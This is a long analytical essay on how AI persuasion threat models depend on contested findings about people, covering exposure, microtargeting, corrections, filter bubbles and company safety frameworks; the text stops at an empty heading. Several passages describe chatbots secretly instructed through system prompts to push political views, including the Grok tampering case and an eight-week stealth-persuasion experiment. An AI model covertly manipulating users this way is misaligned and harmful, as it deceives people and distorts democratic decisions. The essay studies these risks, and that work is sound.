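# How much AI threat models depend on contested findings from social psychology

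## The steps in an AI persuasion threat and the terms needed to test them

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence systems, chiefly chatbots, to change what people believe or do. Scholars, governments and industry leaders have warned that it could undermine elections and public debate. These warnings usually rest on a threat model, which is a step-by-step account of how an AI system, or someone using one, could cause a given harm. Engineers can test the parts of a threat model that concern machines, but other parts are claims about what people read, what persuades them, which falsehoods they believe and whether they later change their minds back. Those claims come from social psychology, communication research and political science, where many famous findings have shrunk or disappeared when other researchers retested them. If a threat model cites a finding that has disappeared,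 its conclusion may be weaker, or it may not have depended on that finding at all.

"Persuasion" can mean honest or dishonest influence. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) use "rational persuasion" only for influence by relevant facts and sound reasons. They use "manipulation" for influence that exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade a person's decisions. Deception, which plants false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation. They concede that real conversations mix rational persuasion and manipulation. They think the interaction is what's new about chatbots, because a chatbot can adjust its approach to each reply, and over a long series of conversations it can influence someone in steps too small to notice.

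### A hidden instruction before a vote

Suppose a company with a popular chatbot, or a government with power over that company, adds a few lines to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation. The lines direct the chatbot to discreetly favour one side of a coming referendum whenever the subject comes up. Nobody outside sees the change, and people vote some weeks later.

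Something like the first half of this has already happened. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, brought up "white genocide" in South Africa for a few hours, even in reply to a question about a baseball player's statistics. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the change bypassed the company's review process. The episode shows that a prompt can make a chatbot promote a political message, but it was so widely noticed that we can learn little from it about a careful attempt.

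Voters have begun to ask chatbots how to vote. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a liberal Democrat who asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for strategic voting options in the Los Angeles mayoral primary. Claude recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman. Nothing suggests that a hidden instruction shaped this answer, but a voter in her place would have had little chance of detecting one.

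Between the hidden instruction and a changed result lie six steps, each with its own assumption about people.

1. The message reaches people. This assumes that they bring politics to a chatbot, or put up with it when the chatbot does. About half of American adults use chatbots, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited by McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Political use is rarer. In a May 2026 poll of 1,892 registered voters, which *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports, 15% planned to seek political information from one. Where the threat model has a social media feed in place of a chatbot, the matching assumption is that the feed encloses people in agreeable material.
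2. The operator fits the message to each person. The assumption is that microtargeting, which means choosing or writing a message for a person or small group on the basis of data about them, moves people more than one message for everybody.
3. People accept it. Political opinions have to give way to argument, even when the argument comes from a machine and the listener started on the other side.
4. People take up false claims with it. They must fail to check, or fail to doubt. An operator might manage without this step, since, as AIhub noted in covering two large chatbot studies, arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission.
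5. Corrections fail to undo it. Journalists and opponents answer back, and the threat model assumes that the answer comes too late, misses the people concerned, or produces a backfire effect, leaving them more convinced of the false claim than before.
6. The changed beliefs alter votes, decisions or institutions. People have to act on what they have come to think.

Researchers have long divided persuasion into steps, and the psychologist William McGuire counted thirteen. *Improving Health Literacy Responsiveness*, a study of brochures in doctors' waiting rooms, points out that communication research easily overlooks the first step, exposure, because researchers usually put the message in front of people themselves. *The VERB™ Campaign Logic Model*, on planning a public-health campaign, takes from McGuire the point that some of the audience drops out at every step. In *A Framework to Assess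 the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) use a shorter version from the political scientist John Zaller, in which a voter must receive a message before accepting it. They criticize nearly all earlier research on AI persuasion for studying acceptance and skipping reception.

People do not always follow this sequence, though. *Psychological processes underlying persuasion* reviews evidence that people can learn a message without changing their attitude, and can change their attitude without learning the message. Effects on action can also differ from effects on opinion. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots urged British adults to sign real petitions. In an exploratory analysis, the chatbots changed opinions mostly among people who did not already support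 the cause, but raised signing mostly among people who did. A chatbot could therefore affect turnout without changing anyone's mind.

The six steps are not equally important. A necessary premise is a claim without which the conclusion of a threat model no longer follows. A supporting citation makes the threat model more plausible, but the conclusion still follows without it. In the referendum case, reach and some effect on what voters do are both necessary premises. Acceptance is necessary if the plan is to convert opponents, but less so if it is to rouse supporters. Tailoring, falsehood and the failure of corrections would each make the harm worse, but none is necessary, because a generic, accurate and one-sided argument could succeed if it reached enough people in the final week.

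### How large is an effect?

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something close to the referendum case. They built their own chatbot platform and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version instructed to argue against their view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever it could avoid arousing suspicion. The rest, the comparison group, used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, some of the comparison group also had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

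An effect size is how large a difference a treatment makes, and it can be stated in several units. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely people's answers spread. If the answers follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall within one SD of the average. Dividing an effect by the SD lets researchers compare studies that used different questionnaires. An effect in percentage points is how many more people in a hundred give a certain answer, for instance that they support a policy. A correlation (r) measures, from −1 to 1, how closely two things go together, here receiving the treatment and holding the opinion. The table gives the two results from Velez and colleagues in each unit. The correlations and ranks are calculated from the SD figures with standard formulas, which assume two groups of equal size and a bell curve.

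| Unit | Eight weeks of hidden argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support for a basic income of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Correlation (r) | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Rank of the average treated person among 100 untreated people | 51st | 64th |

Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, call an r of 0.05 very small for explaining single events, 0.10 still small, 0.20 medium and 0.30 large. By these benchmarks, the open conversation had close to a medium effect and the hidden campaign's effect was below 0.05. But they also warn that tiny effects can add up over many occasions, and a single percentage point can decide a close election. It is uncertain whether the hidden campaign produced even that point, because the 95% interval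 around the estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7.

The figure of 0.034 SD is also an average over people who received the argument and people who never did. With the hidden instruction, the share of participants who had at least one conversation containing arguments for the intended side rose by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of roughly 0.07 SD on those the argument reached. In Zaller's terms, the average effect is reception times acceptance. Poor reach therefore cut the average effect by about half, but it does not explain why the people reached moved by only 0.07 SD, against 0.36 SD after the open conversation.

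### Kinds of study, and what gets into print

The open conversation was a survey experiment, a randomized study in which researchers recruit people, show them a message or hold a conversation with them, and question them about it. The eight-week study was a field experiment, a randomized study of people going about ordinary activities. A survey experiment can show what happens once a persuasive conversation takes place, but not how often one would take place. Field experiments come closer to showing this, but seldom fully do. For example, Velez and colleagues paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week, and the participants knew they were in a study. A result's external validity is how far it holds for other people, settings or AI systems.

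Replication is a test of an earlier claim with new evidence, usually by other researchers but sometimes by the original team. Hackenburg and colleagues ran two studies and found in the first that a chatbot raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points. In the second, which used new participants and new persuasion strategies, it raised signing by 19.7 points. The finding held up, but because the strategies changed, nobody can tell how much of the difference between the two results was due to chance.

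AI persuasion is also harder to test because the models keep changing. In 2025 Chen and colleagues found chatbots about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements. A year later, three of the same researchers tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than the advertisements (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*). The earlier result may have been right about the earlier models, so the newer one is hardly a failed replication.

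Publication bias is the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null results, and it inflates published effects even when every researcher is honest. Suppose a tactic truly moves people by 0.1 SD, and many teams each try it on 50 people and compare them with 50 others. Chance will scatter their results with a standard error of about 0.2 SD, so a positive result will usually count as statistically significant only if it is about 0.4 SD or more. If journals publish only those results, readers will see an effect at least four times too large. This is one reason to take seriously Funder and Ozer's warning that a correlation of 0.40 or more in psychology is probably a gross overestimate.

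### Four meanings of "contested"

A critic who calls a finding contested may mean that the effect is absent. OpenAI's risk assessment of its o1 model rated political persuasion a "medium risk" mainly because raters judged the model's messages persuasive. Chen and colleagues object that how persuasive a message seems rarely correlates with how far it moves people, so the rating could be far too high or far too low. But absence is hard to establish. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between how much each changed opinions and how many signatures it produced was 0.05. With only 15 points, a conventional 95% interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.5, so the study found no evidence of a link but can't rule out a sizeable one in either direction.

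More often the effect is real but much smaller than first reported, which is a common result when large projects repeat social science experiments. The threat model may still hold with the smaller effect, depending on how far the original estimate exceeded what the threat requires.

An effect can also hold only in some conditions. Velez and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on microtargeting by Ben Tappin and others. Both randomly chosen and optimized messages changed opinions on basic income, but only the targeted messages clearly did so on an immigration policy. The experiment therefore gives no single answer to whether microtargeting works, and someone could cite it to support either a yes or a no.

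Finally, researchers may never have measured the effect in the setting that matters. Until November 2026, they had almost never measured covert persuasion by a chatbot in everyday use, and the new experiment covers only one low-salience issue. It did not test a heated election, where Velez and colleagues would expect a smaller effect, or a model trained to persuade rather than just told to, which might have a larger one. Such a gap should not count as evidence for or against the threat model.

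### What a failed finding does to a risk estimate

If an AI threat depends on a finding, the failure of that finding makes the danger smaller, but this is not necessarily true of other findings. For example, anyone who assumed that a hidden instruction would reach all of a chatbot's users must now lower their estimate of the danger. Four in ten people whose chatbot had such an instruction never saw a mention of basic income, even after the researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to the platform to encourage it.

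*How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) reports research in which highly customized messages worked no better than a single basic argument. This counts against the well-known theory that AI is dangerous because it can tailor messages. But the basic argument still persuaded people, so the estimate for the referendum case can stay the same. It could arguably be raised a little, because an operator who needs no personal data has an easier job.

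A chatbot that barely changes people's opinions can still have a large effect on their behaviour. In the second petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight persuasion strategies. All eight raised signing by at least 16 percentage points, although some produced no significant change in support for the petition. A safety test that measured only opinions would have passed the strategies with the weakest effect on support as harmless.

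## Where AI risk arguments use these claims

A claim about people is a necessary premise of an argument, rather than only a supporting citation, if the conclusion doesn't follow without it. The same claim can be essential to an intermediate point in a paper but irrelevant to the final one.

### Clogger, premise by premise

Scientific American's *How AI Could Take Over Elections*, a 2023 essay by the political scientist Archon Fung and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, imagines a machine called Clogger. A campaign hires it to maximize its candidate's chance of winning. Clogger writes to each voter individually, learns by trial and error which messages work, and adjusts to the replies. The essay names no study of persuasion. Its argument runs roughly like this:

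1. A language model can write a different message for every voter, throughout a campaign.
2. The campaign can collect data on each voter, deliver the messages and observe the response. (Partly social psychology, because voters have to pay attention.)
3. A message fitted to a person changes that person's vote more than a common message would. (Social psychology.)
4. The machine learns which messages work best. (Partly social psychology, because voters have to respond to some messages more than to others.)
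5. Enough people change their vote, or change their mind about voting at all, to swing the election. (Social psychology.)
6. Rival campaigns buy similar machines because they dare not go without.
7. The election therefore goes to the better machine, whatever its candidate stands for.
8. An election won in this way is not democratic, even if the speeches, voting and counting go on as usual.

The conclusion holds even without the claim about tailoring (3), because a machine that tried out thousands of messages and sent everyone the best one could still swing a close election. But the conclusion does require that enough votes change (5). If too few do, campaigns might still buy the machines, since the arms race requires only that managers believe the machines work, but the campaigns would waste their money and the software would not decide who became president.

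Votes can change without anyone being argued out of an opinion. Clogger might bury political news under messages about sport, send off-putting advertisements when an opponent's message arrives, or make it look as if a voter's family and friends support its candidate. Evidence against any one of these techniques would weaken the argument only slightly, because refuting the premise would take evidence against all of them.

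The essay assumes, without saying so, that the effects of repeated messages add up. In its mock disclosure, Clogger's expected effect from a single message is a 0.0002% increase in a voter's chance of supporting the candidate. If that means percentage points, one message to 100 million people yields 200 votes. A thousand messages to each person would yield 200,000 votes only if every message worked as well as the first. The total could be far smaller if people tire of the messages or if every message sways the same few wavering voters.

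Tailoring matters more to the essay's remedies than to its warning. Fung and Lessig recommend stronger privacy protection, because every piece of personal data withheld from Clogger would make it less effective. If tailoring adds little, this remedy would do little to reduce the danger. They also want campaigns to disclose when a machine wrote a message, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, reports that labelling content as AI-generated has not proven effective at reducing manipulation.

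### Weak citations in a stronger argument

In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) argue that persuasive AI could contribute to a loss of human control over the future. As part of this argument, they claim that persuasion works best when it is personal. Their evidence is a publication by the consultancy McKinsey, which reports that 76% of customers are frustrated when recommendations aren't personalized and 78% say they are more likely to buy again from companies that personalize. These figures describe customers' opinions about shopping and don't show that tailored messages changed anyone's beliefs.

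The citation is poor, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Much of that passage is about cost. Campaigns now pay for advertising and rely on volunteers to knock on doors. An AI system could replace most of the volunteers and talk to millions of people at once, even if it gave everyone the same message.

Conformity is harder to remove from the risk arguments. Burtell and Woodside warn that many automated accounts could make an opinion look popular, and that people would then adopt it because they tend to conform to the views of those around them. They cite no source for this tendency. Without it, fake popularity would mislead people about what others think but would not change their own views, so the danger would be much smaller. They also say that nobody yet knows whether people conform in this way in private conversations with an AI.

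Their main conclusion doesn't depend on either claim. They ask what would happen if AI systems were more persuasive than, say, 99% of humans. People's beliefs might then follow those of the machines, or of the few people who run them. This does assume that something could be that persuasive. Studies of today's advertisements can make that seem more or less likely, but can't settle it.

### Arguments from measured effects

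The section on manipulation in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* depends much more directly on experiments, and lists seven in a table. In one, 1,242 people answered trivia questions with money at stake. Conversations with an AI changed their beliefs about the right answer by 17 percentage points, compared with 9 points for conversations with other people. In another, with only 108 participants, AI sabotage raised people's error rate by 40 points. The report concludes from experiments like these that AI can influence people at least as effectively as non-expert humans can. Without the experiments there would be no reason to accept this conclusion, so a series of failed replications would seriously undermine it.

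The argument could again do without the claim about personalization. The report calls the evidence on it mixed, since some studies found a gain of about 3 percentage points and others found little or none.

These experiments point to harm in the world only if their effects carry over into ordinary life, which the report does not assume. It finds limited systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread, or that it works well compared with human manipulation, and estimates that about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is AI-generated. It also gives reasons to expect weaker effects outside the laboratory. Getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it, being wrong has worse consequences for people in real life than in a study, and people who hear competing views may be less swayed by any one of them. These reasons are largely theoretical, and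 some are themselves claims about human psychology, so they should have to pass the deletion test too.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a danger to whole societies, in which AI shifts public attitudes on critical topics and spreads misinformation or polarization. It cites experiments on people as evidence, but in its new tests the models tried to persuade another language model. The ten models tested reversed its opinion in 82% to 99% of cases and manipulated its vote in 65% to 94%.

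These figures apply to the public only if people yield to persuasion as language models do, and Liu and colleagues give a good reason to doubt that. They attribute the models' weakness to a "compliance-obedience bias" that develops because training rewards models for catering to users. To reduce it, they used 9,566 records of human behaviour to teach two models how people resist persuasion. The average shift in opinion then fell by 62% in one model and 49% in the other.

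Even if a model can't stand in for a person, the tests show that AI agents are easy to persuade, which matters if such agents make decisions. The conclusion about society would then have to rest on the laboratory's earlier experiment with human participants, which covered nine controversial topics and found that more capable models were more persuasive.

### Arguments from far more capable systems

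Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from the GPT-3 era, begins by conceding much of the sceptics' case. Barnes thinks the effects of persuasion on social media are probably exaggerated. Canvassing seems to achieve little, propaganda's measured effect on vote share is often only a point or two, and about 5% of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017. Evolution should also have made people hard to manipulate in a short exchange with someone they have no reason to trust. Because the essay starts from these concessions, its argument would not be weakened if a famous study of advertising failed to replicate.

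Barnes argues that the time available for personal interaction currently limits persuasion. Friends and partners probably shape people's views far more than any advertisement, and AI could offer that kind of contact to everyone. In one scenario Barnes describes, an AI companion forms an emotional bond with its user and gains the influence of a charismatic, opinionated partner. In another, an assistant proves so reliable on everyday matters that users can check that they come to trust it on matters they can't.

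Barnes gave each of these a 30% chance of becoming technically possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. Barnes gave a 15% chance to a much stronger form of persuasion, in which an AI wins the lasting trust of about half the people who talk to it, even after they are warned that it may lie. Barnes calls these numbers "very made-up", and guesses that the whole threat is about a tenth as large as the threat from powerful AI pursuing goals its makers never intended.

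The argument still depends on a few assumptions about people. They must spend a great deal of time with these systems, and that time must give the systems influence over what they think. Barnes admits that data on the influence of friends and partners is hard to get. If AI companions turned out to have no such influence, a trusted assistant could still provide a route, but neither route would work if prolonged contact with a trusted AI had no effect on people's opinions.

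The premise about time looks better supported than it did. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, ChatGPT grew from 200 million weekly users to 700 million in a year, and tens of millions of people use AI companions. The premise about influence looks weaker, because the eight-week experiment with a hidden instruction barely changed people's views. That is some evidence against the assistant route, but eight weeks is short compared with a marriage, and the chatbot was not designed as a companion.

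Barnes's argument, like the one about systems more persuasive than 99% of humans, can still hold after nearly any failed replication. The drawback is that little direct evidence supports it, and people disagree about how much weight such extrapolation deserves.

These documents also make smaller claims about people, some with better sources than others.

| Claim about people | Who makes it | Evidence cited | If we delete it |
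|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms lead users to ever more extreme content | Burtell and Woodside | A Mozilla report and a Wall Street Journal investigation | The main conclusion stands |
| People misjudge how common other people's views are | Burtell and Woodside | Research on Americans' estimates of the size of social groups | Faking popularity looks harder |
| People feel a loss more than an equal gain | El-Sayed and colleagues | Tversky and Kahneman (1992) | The conclusion stands, since this is one example of a mental shortcut |
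| People want to preserve their ideologies and impose them on others | Barnes | None where the claim appears | The forecast of closed ideological groups weakens, though aggressive ideologies could still outgrow others |
| Clumsy persuasion hardens people's original views | Liu and colleagues | Their laboratory's earlier experiment | The conclusion stands, and weak models look slightly more dangerous |

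Liu and colleagues use the term "backfire effect" when a failed attempt at persuasion of any kind, not only a failed correction, strengthens the original opinion. Evidence about whether corrections backfire does not necessarily apply to other kinds of persuasion, or vice versa.

### Arguments from autonomy, and the European ban

Some objections to manipulation hardly depend on how well it works. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish between the harm persuasion leads to and the harm in the process itself. On many philosophical accounts, manipulation wrongs people by failing to respect their capacity to decide for themselves, even if nothing bad follows, although other moral considerations can outweigh this. On these accounts, a chatbot that manipulated millions of people would still wrong them even if it barely changed their views. Some power to influence is still necessary, because El-Sayed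 and colleagues' definition covers only outputs "likely to convince" people to shape, reinforce or change their behaviours, beliefs or preferences.

Another argument for precaution is that people have too many conversations with AI for humans to review them all. Because this argument is about scale, it doesn't depend on any finding in psychology.

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain kinds of manipulation since February 2025. The ban covers AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or subliminal ones, which work beyond a person's consciousness. The system must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also cause them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. El-Sayed and colleagues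 quote the 2023 draft, which has nearly the same wording as the Act adopted in 2024.

If subliminal messages turned out to have no effect on real decisions, one phrase in the law would serve no purpose. The ban would still apply, because it also covers deception that people can see and hear.

The ban applies only when someone takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken, so to enforce it a regulator has to show cause and effect in each case. Suppose a hidden instruction moved a referendum by one percentage point. An experiment might establish the average effect, but nobody could identify the voters it had swayed. The ban also refers to a "group of persons", which may help a regulator argue from the average. Even so, the weaker the measured effects of AI persuasion are, the harder it will be to prove a violation. Contested findings in psychology therefore matter a good deal for enforcing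 the ban, though they have little bearing on whether it is justified.

### Why Google tests for manipulation and OpenAI dropped it

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks set out which dangerous abilities the companies test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, and five months later, in 2025, Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own.

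In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation. A model that reaches this level could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that the company had developed new tests to track the ability. Google DeepMind (2026) described a study in which researchers measured people's attitudes, randomly assigned them to a model or to a comparison without AI, and then measured their attitudes again along with their behaviour. The study aimed to find out how effectively a model manipulates people and how prone it is to do so.

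Under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), which was in force as of mid-2026, a model reaches the manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" in a way that could reasonably result in severe harm. Google calls the level exploratory and research in the area "nascent". The same version introduced lower thresholds for significant but less than severe harm from weapons and from AI that might escape human control, but it has no lower threshold for manipulation. A model that could move a close election by a percentage point might therefore not reach any manipulation threshold, since the existing one requires substantial changes in beliefs and behavior.

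Google's framework doesn't rest on any particular theory of persuasion, so the reason for testing would remain even if a famous finding were overturned. But the decision on how closely to guard such a model against theft does depend partly on a claim about people. Google recommends moderate security because it expects the harm to come relatively slowly and thinks society has viable defences against large-scale misuse. If those defences include fact-checking, public warnings and opposing voices, the recommendation depends on whether they work.

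OpenAI originally tracked persuasion as one of four risks, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and rated its o1 model a medium persuasion risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed the category that April. To be tracked, a risk now has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI wrote that persuasion does not fit the criteria, but did not specify which ones it fails. It also wrote that many of the challenges need society-wide solutions.

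None of this shows that AI persuades poorly. A rigged referendum might kill nobody and cause no damage measurable in money, so it could fall short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm even if AI persuasion were known to work extremely well. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe suggested to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators.

The requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy involves a claim about people. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi identified this requirement as the only technical ground for excluding persuasion, and objected that persuasion could easily be impossible to stop or undo once it has begun. The exclusion is easier to defend if people who have been misled usually change their minds later, but thezvi has a point if they don't, or if the vote has already taken place.

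OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moves persuasion out of the framework and leaves it to the company's rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations. The restrictions on campaigning would rule out a Clogger built on OpenAI's models whether or not it won any votes. But OpenAI no longer commits to measuring persuasive ability before release or to holding back a model that has too much of it.

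OpenAI may still change its position. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework after its model Astra came close to a critical level of hacking ability. *Path to Astra*, in which OpenAI announced on 1 September that the model had reached that level, still linked to the April 2025 framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, assesses biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities as tracked risks, but not persuasion.

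## Whether algorithms enclose people in filter bubbles

If social media feeds show people only material they agree with, those people should be easier to mislead and harder to correct, because they never see opposing arguments. This worry rests on two separate claims that public debate often treats as one.

The activist and entrepreneur Eli Pariser coined the term "filter bubble" in a 2011 book. Search engines and social networks rank what they show by what each person has liked before, and Pariser feared that this would create "a unique universe of information for each of us". In his account, the algorithm narrows what people see without their choosing it, so the claim is false if people see material at least as varied with a ranking algorithm as they would without one.

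*Social media echo chambers and political polarization* describes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein as a leading proponent of the view that social networking sites let like-minded people find one another, so that they hear only what reinforces their politics. This account partly blames ranking algorithms, but an echo chamber could form without them. To refute the claim, researchers would have to show that most people regularly encounter opposing views in at least one of the sources they use, including television and newspapers.

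The Reuters Institute's *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, a literature review with sources up to 2021, points out that data from a single platform can never show that someone is in an echo chamber. A person surrounded by strong partisans on Twitter may still watch the BBC.

Both claims are about what people see. Without an experiment, it is much harder to tell whether that changes what they think.

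### What people read

Flaxman, Goel and Rao (2016), in *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption*, studied browsing records from March to May 2013 for 1.2 million Americans who had installed a Microsoft toolbar and agreed to share their data. They concentrated on the 50,383 people (4%) who read at least ten substantive news articles and two opinion pieces in that time.

Each news outlet received a score, the estimated share of its readers who had voted Republican in the latest presidential election. Among the most popular outlets it ran from 0.30 for the BBC to 0.61 for Newsmax. A reader's own score, μ, is the typical score of the outlets he or she reads. Segregation is then the typical distance between two readers, i and j, picked at random:

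segregation = √E[(μᵢ − μⱼ)²] = √2 × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of readers' scores. Overall segregation was 0.11, roughly the distance between ABC News and Fox News, and it varied with how people reached an article.

| Route to the article | Segregation, descriptive news | Segregation, opinion pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Google News | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Direct visit to the outlet | 0.11 | 0.13 |
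| Social media | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Search engine | 0.12 | 0.20 |

In the opinion column, readers were furthest apart when they arrived through search or social media, which seems to support Pariser. But each reader also saw more from the other side through those two routes. Both can happen at once. For example, suppose Ann always visits one outlet with a score of 0.40 and Bob always visits one with a score of 0.50. Through a search engine, Ann reads outlets at 0.25 and 0.50, and Bob reads outlets at 0.40 and 0.70. The distance between their averages grows from 0.10 to 0.175, even though each of them reads more widely.

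Neither effect mattered much in 2013, because people seldom used these routes for news. Direct visits made up 79% of descriptive news reading and 67% of opinion reading, and only about one in 300 clicks from Facebook led to substantive news. People's own reading habits were already narrow, with about 78% of readers getting most of their news from a single publication, usually a mainstream one. For readers away from the political centre, less than 5% of the partisan articles they read came from the other side.

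The records can't show why search readers were so far apart. The ranking may have been responsible, but someone who types "obamacare" will get different results from someone who types "health care reform", and two people with identical results may click on different ones. *Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed to on Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2023) later compared what Google showed people with what they clicked, and found that the users' choices were more partisan than the search results.

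The Reuters Institute review found no support for the filter bubble hypothesis. Across several countries, people who used search engines and social media generally had slightly more varied news diets than people who didn't. According to the reviewers, this is because a search can return an outlet that the person would never have visited, and because people on social media for other purposes come across news by accident. The baseline for this comparison is very low, since the median person in Britain used one online news source a week.

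Few people are in echo chambers, meaning that they use only news sources with one political slant. A 2020 survey found about 2% of people in Britain in a left-leaning echo chamber and about 5% in a right-leaning one. The United States was the outlier among the seven countries surveyed, with more than 10% of people in one. In every country, far more people didn't regularly read any online news than were in an echo chamber.

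### Why the studies disagree

A 2025 systematic review of 129 echo chamber studies attributed much of the disagreement among them to differences in method. Studies of who connects with whom on a platform tended to find echo chambers, while surveys and studies of what people were exposed to tended not to.

These methods measure different behaviors in different groups of people. A map of political sharing on Twitter includes only people who share political posts, and they are more partisan than most. It also records what they endorse, so someone who reads an opponent's post every morning but never shares one looks enclosed.

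Browsing records show what people read online, but they miss much of what happens inside apps and all television viewing. Studies that use these records also usually classify an article by its outlet, so a liberal column in a conservative newspaper counts as conservative. Surveys can cover the whole media diet, but they rely on people's memory of it, which is poor.

The answer can also depend on whom we count. Many people who read partisan news look enclosed, but most people overall look uninterested. In a close election, the smaller group might still matter because strong partisans vote and talk to others, though they are also the people an operator would find hardest to convert.

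### What happened when researchers changed Facebook's feed

Facebook's own data gives the most complete picture of a single platform. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, analysed the feeds of all of Facebook's active adult users in the United States in the summer of 2020. The median user got 50.4% of their content from friends, pages and groups with the same political leaning, and 14.7% from those with the opposite leaning. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters from their own side. But most of this content wasn't political, and political content made up only 6.9% of what the median user saw.

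The researchers then reduced like-minded content for some of 23,377 consenting users from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Like-minded content made up 36.2% of what the treated users saw, compared with 53.7% in the comparison group. Most of what replaced it came from politically neutral sources, and only a little came from the other side. When treated users saw a like-minded post, they were more likely to engage with it than before.

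None of the eight attitudes the researchers chose in advance changed measurably. These included dislike of the other party (affective polarization), ideological extremity and belief in false claims. The study was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each.

This is strong evidence that cutting like-minded content in feeds by a third would not have made Americans more moderate that autumn, but weaker evidence about how they came to hold their views. The participants had typically spent years on Facebook, and for ethical reasons the researchers only reduced like-minded content, so they could not learn what adding it would do.

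Andrew Guess and colleagues ran a companion experiment over the same three months, with more than 20,000 users each on Facebook and Instagram. When they replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first, people spent much less time on both platforms. According to *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary from IDDP, an institute at George Washington University, people also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they saw more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

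That last result gives Pariser some support, because it suggests that Facebook's ranking had been filtering out some politically moderate content. But the researchers again detected no change in polarization or political attitudes. Neil Malhotra, a co-author, suggested in Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization* that attitudes are "very sticky", and that people who find their feed less engaging may turn to cable television or other websites. He also cautioned that the results apply only to the algorithms in use in autumn 2020.

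Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud, which Guess and colleagues had not reported. For part of the study, their comparison group therefore had a temporary algorithm that showed less misinformation, instead of the ordinary one. Courthouse News reported that Michael Wagner, the study's independent observer, told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely.

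The criticism greatly affects Guess and colleagues' finding that the ranked feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. In separate data, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election. If the emergency changes caused that whole drop and applied throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm would have shown only about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and the changes began weeks after the experiment did, but it suggests that part of the advantage credited to Facebook's algorithm came from its emergency settings.

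The emergency changes to the algorithm cast less doubt on the finding that attitudes did not change. The chronological group saw more untrustworthy content without any detectable change in attitudes, which weakens the argument that the ordinary algorithm would have polarized people even though the emergency one did not. In the experiment on like-minded sources, both groups had ranked feeds during the emergency, so the comparison between them should still be fair for that period. Neither experiment provides much evidence about an ordinary year.

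### What happened on X

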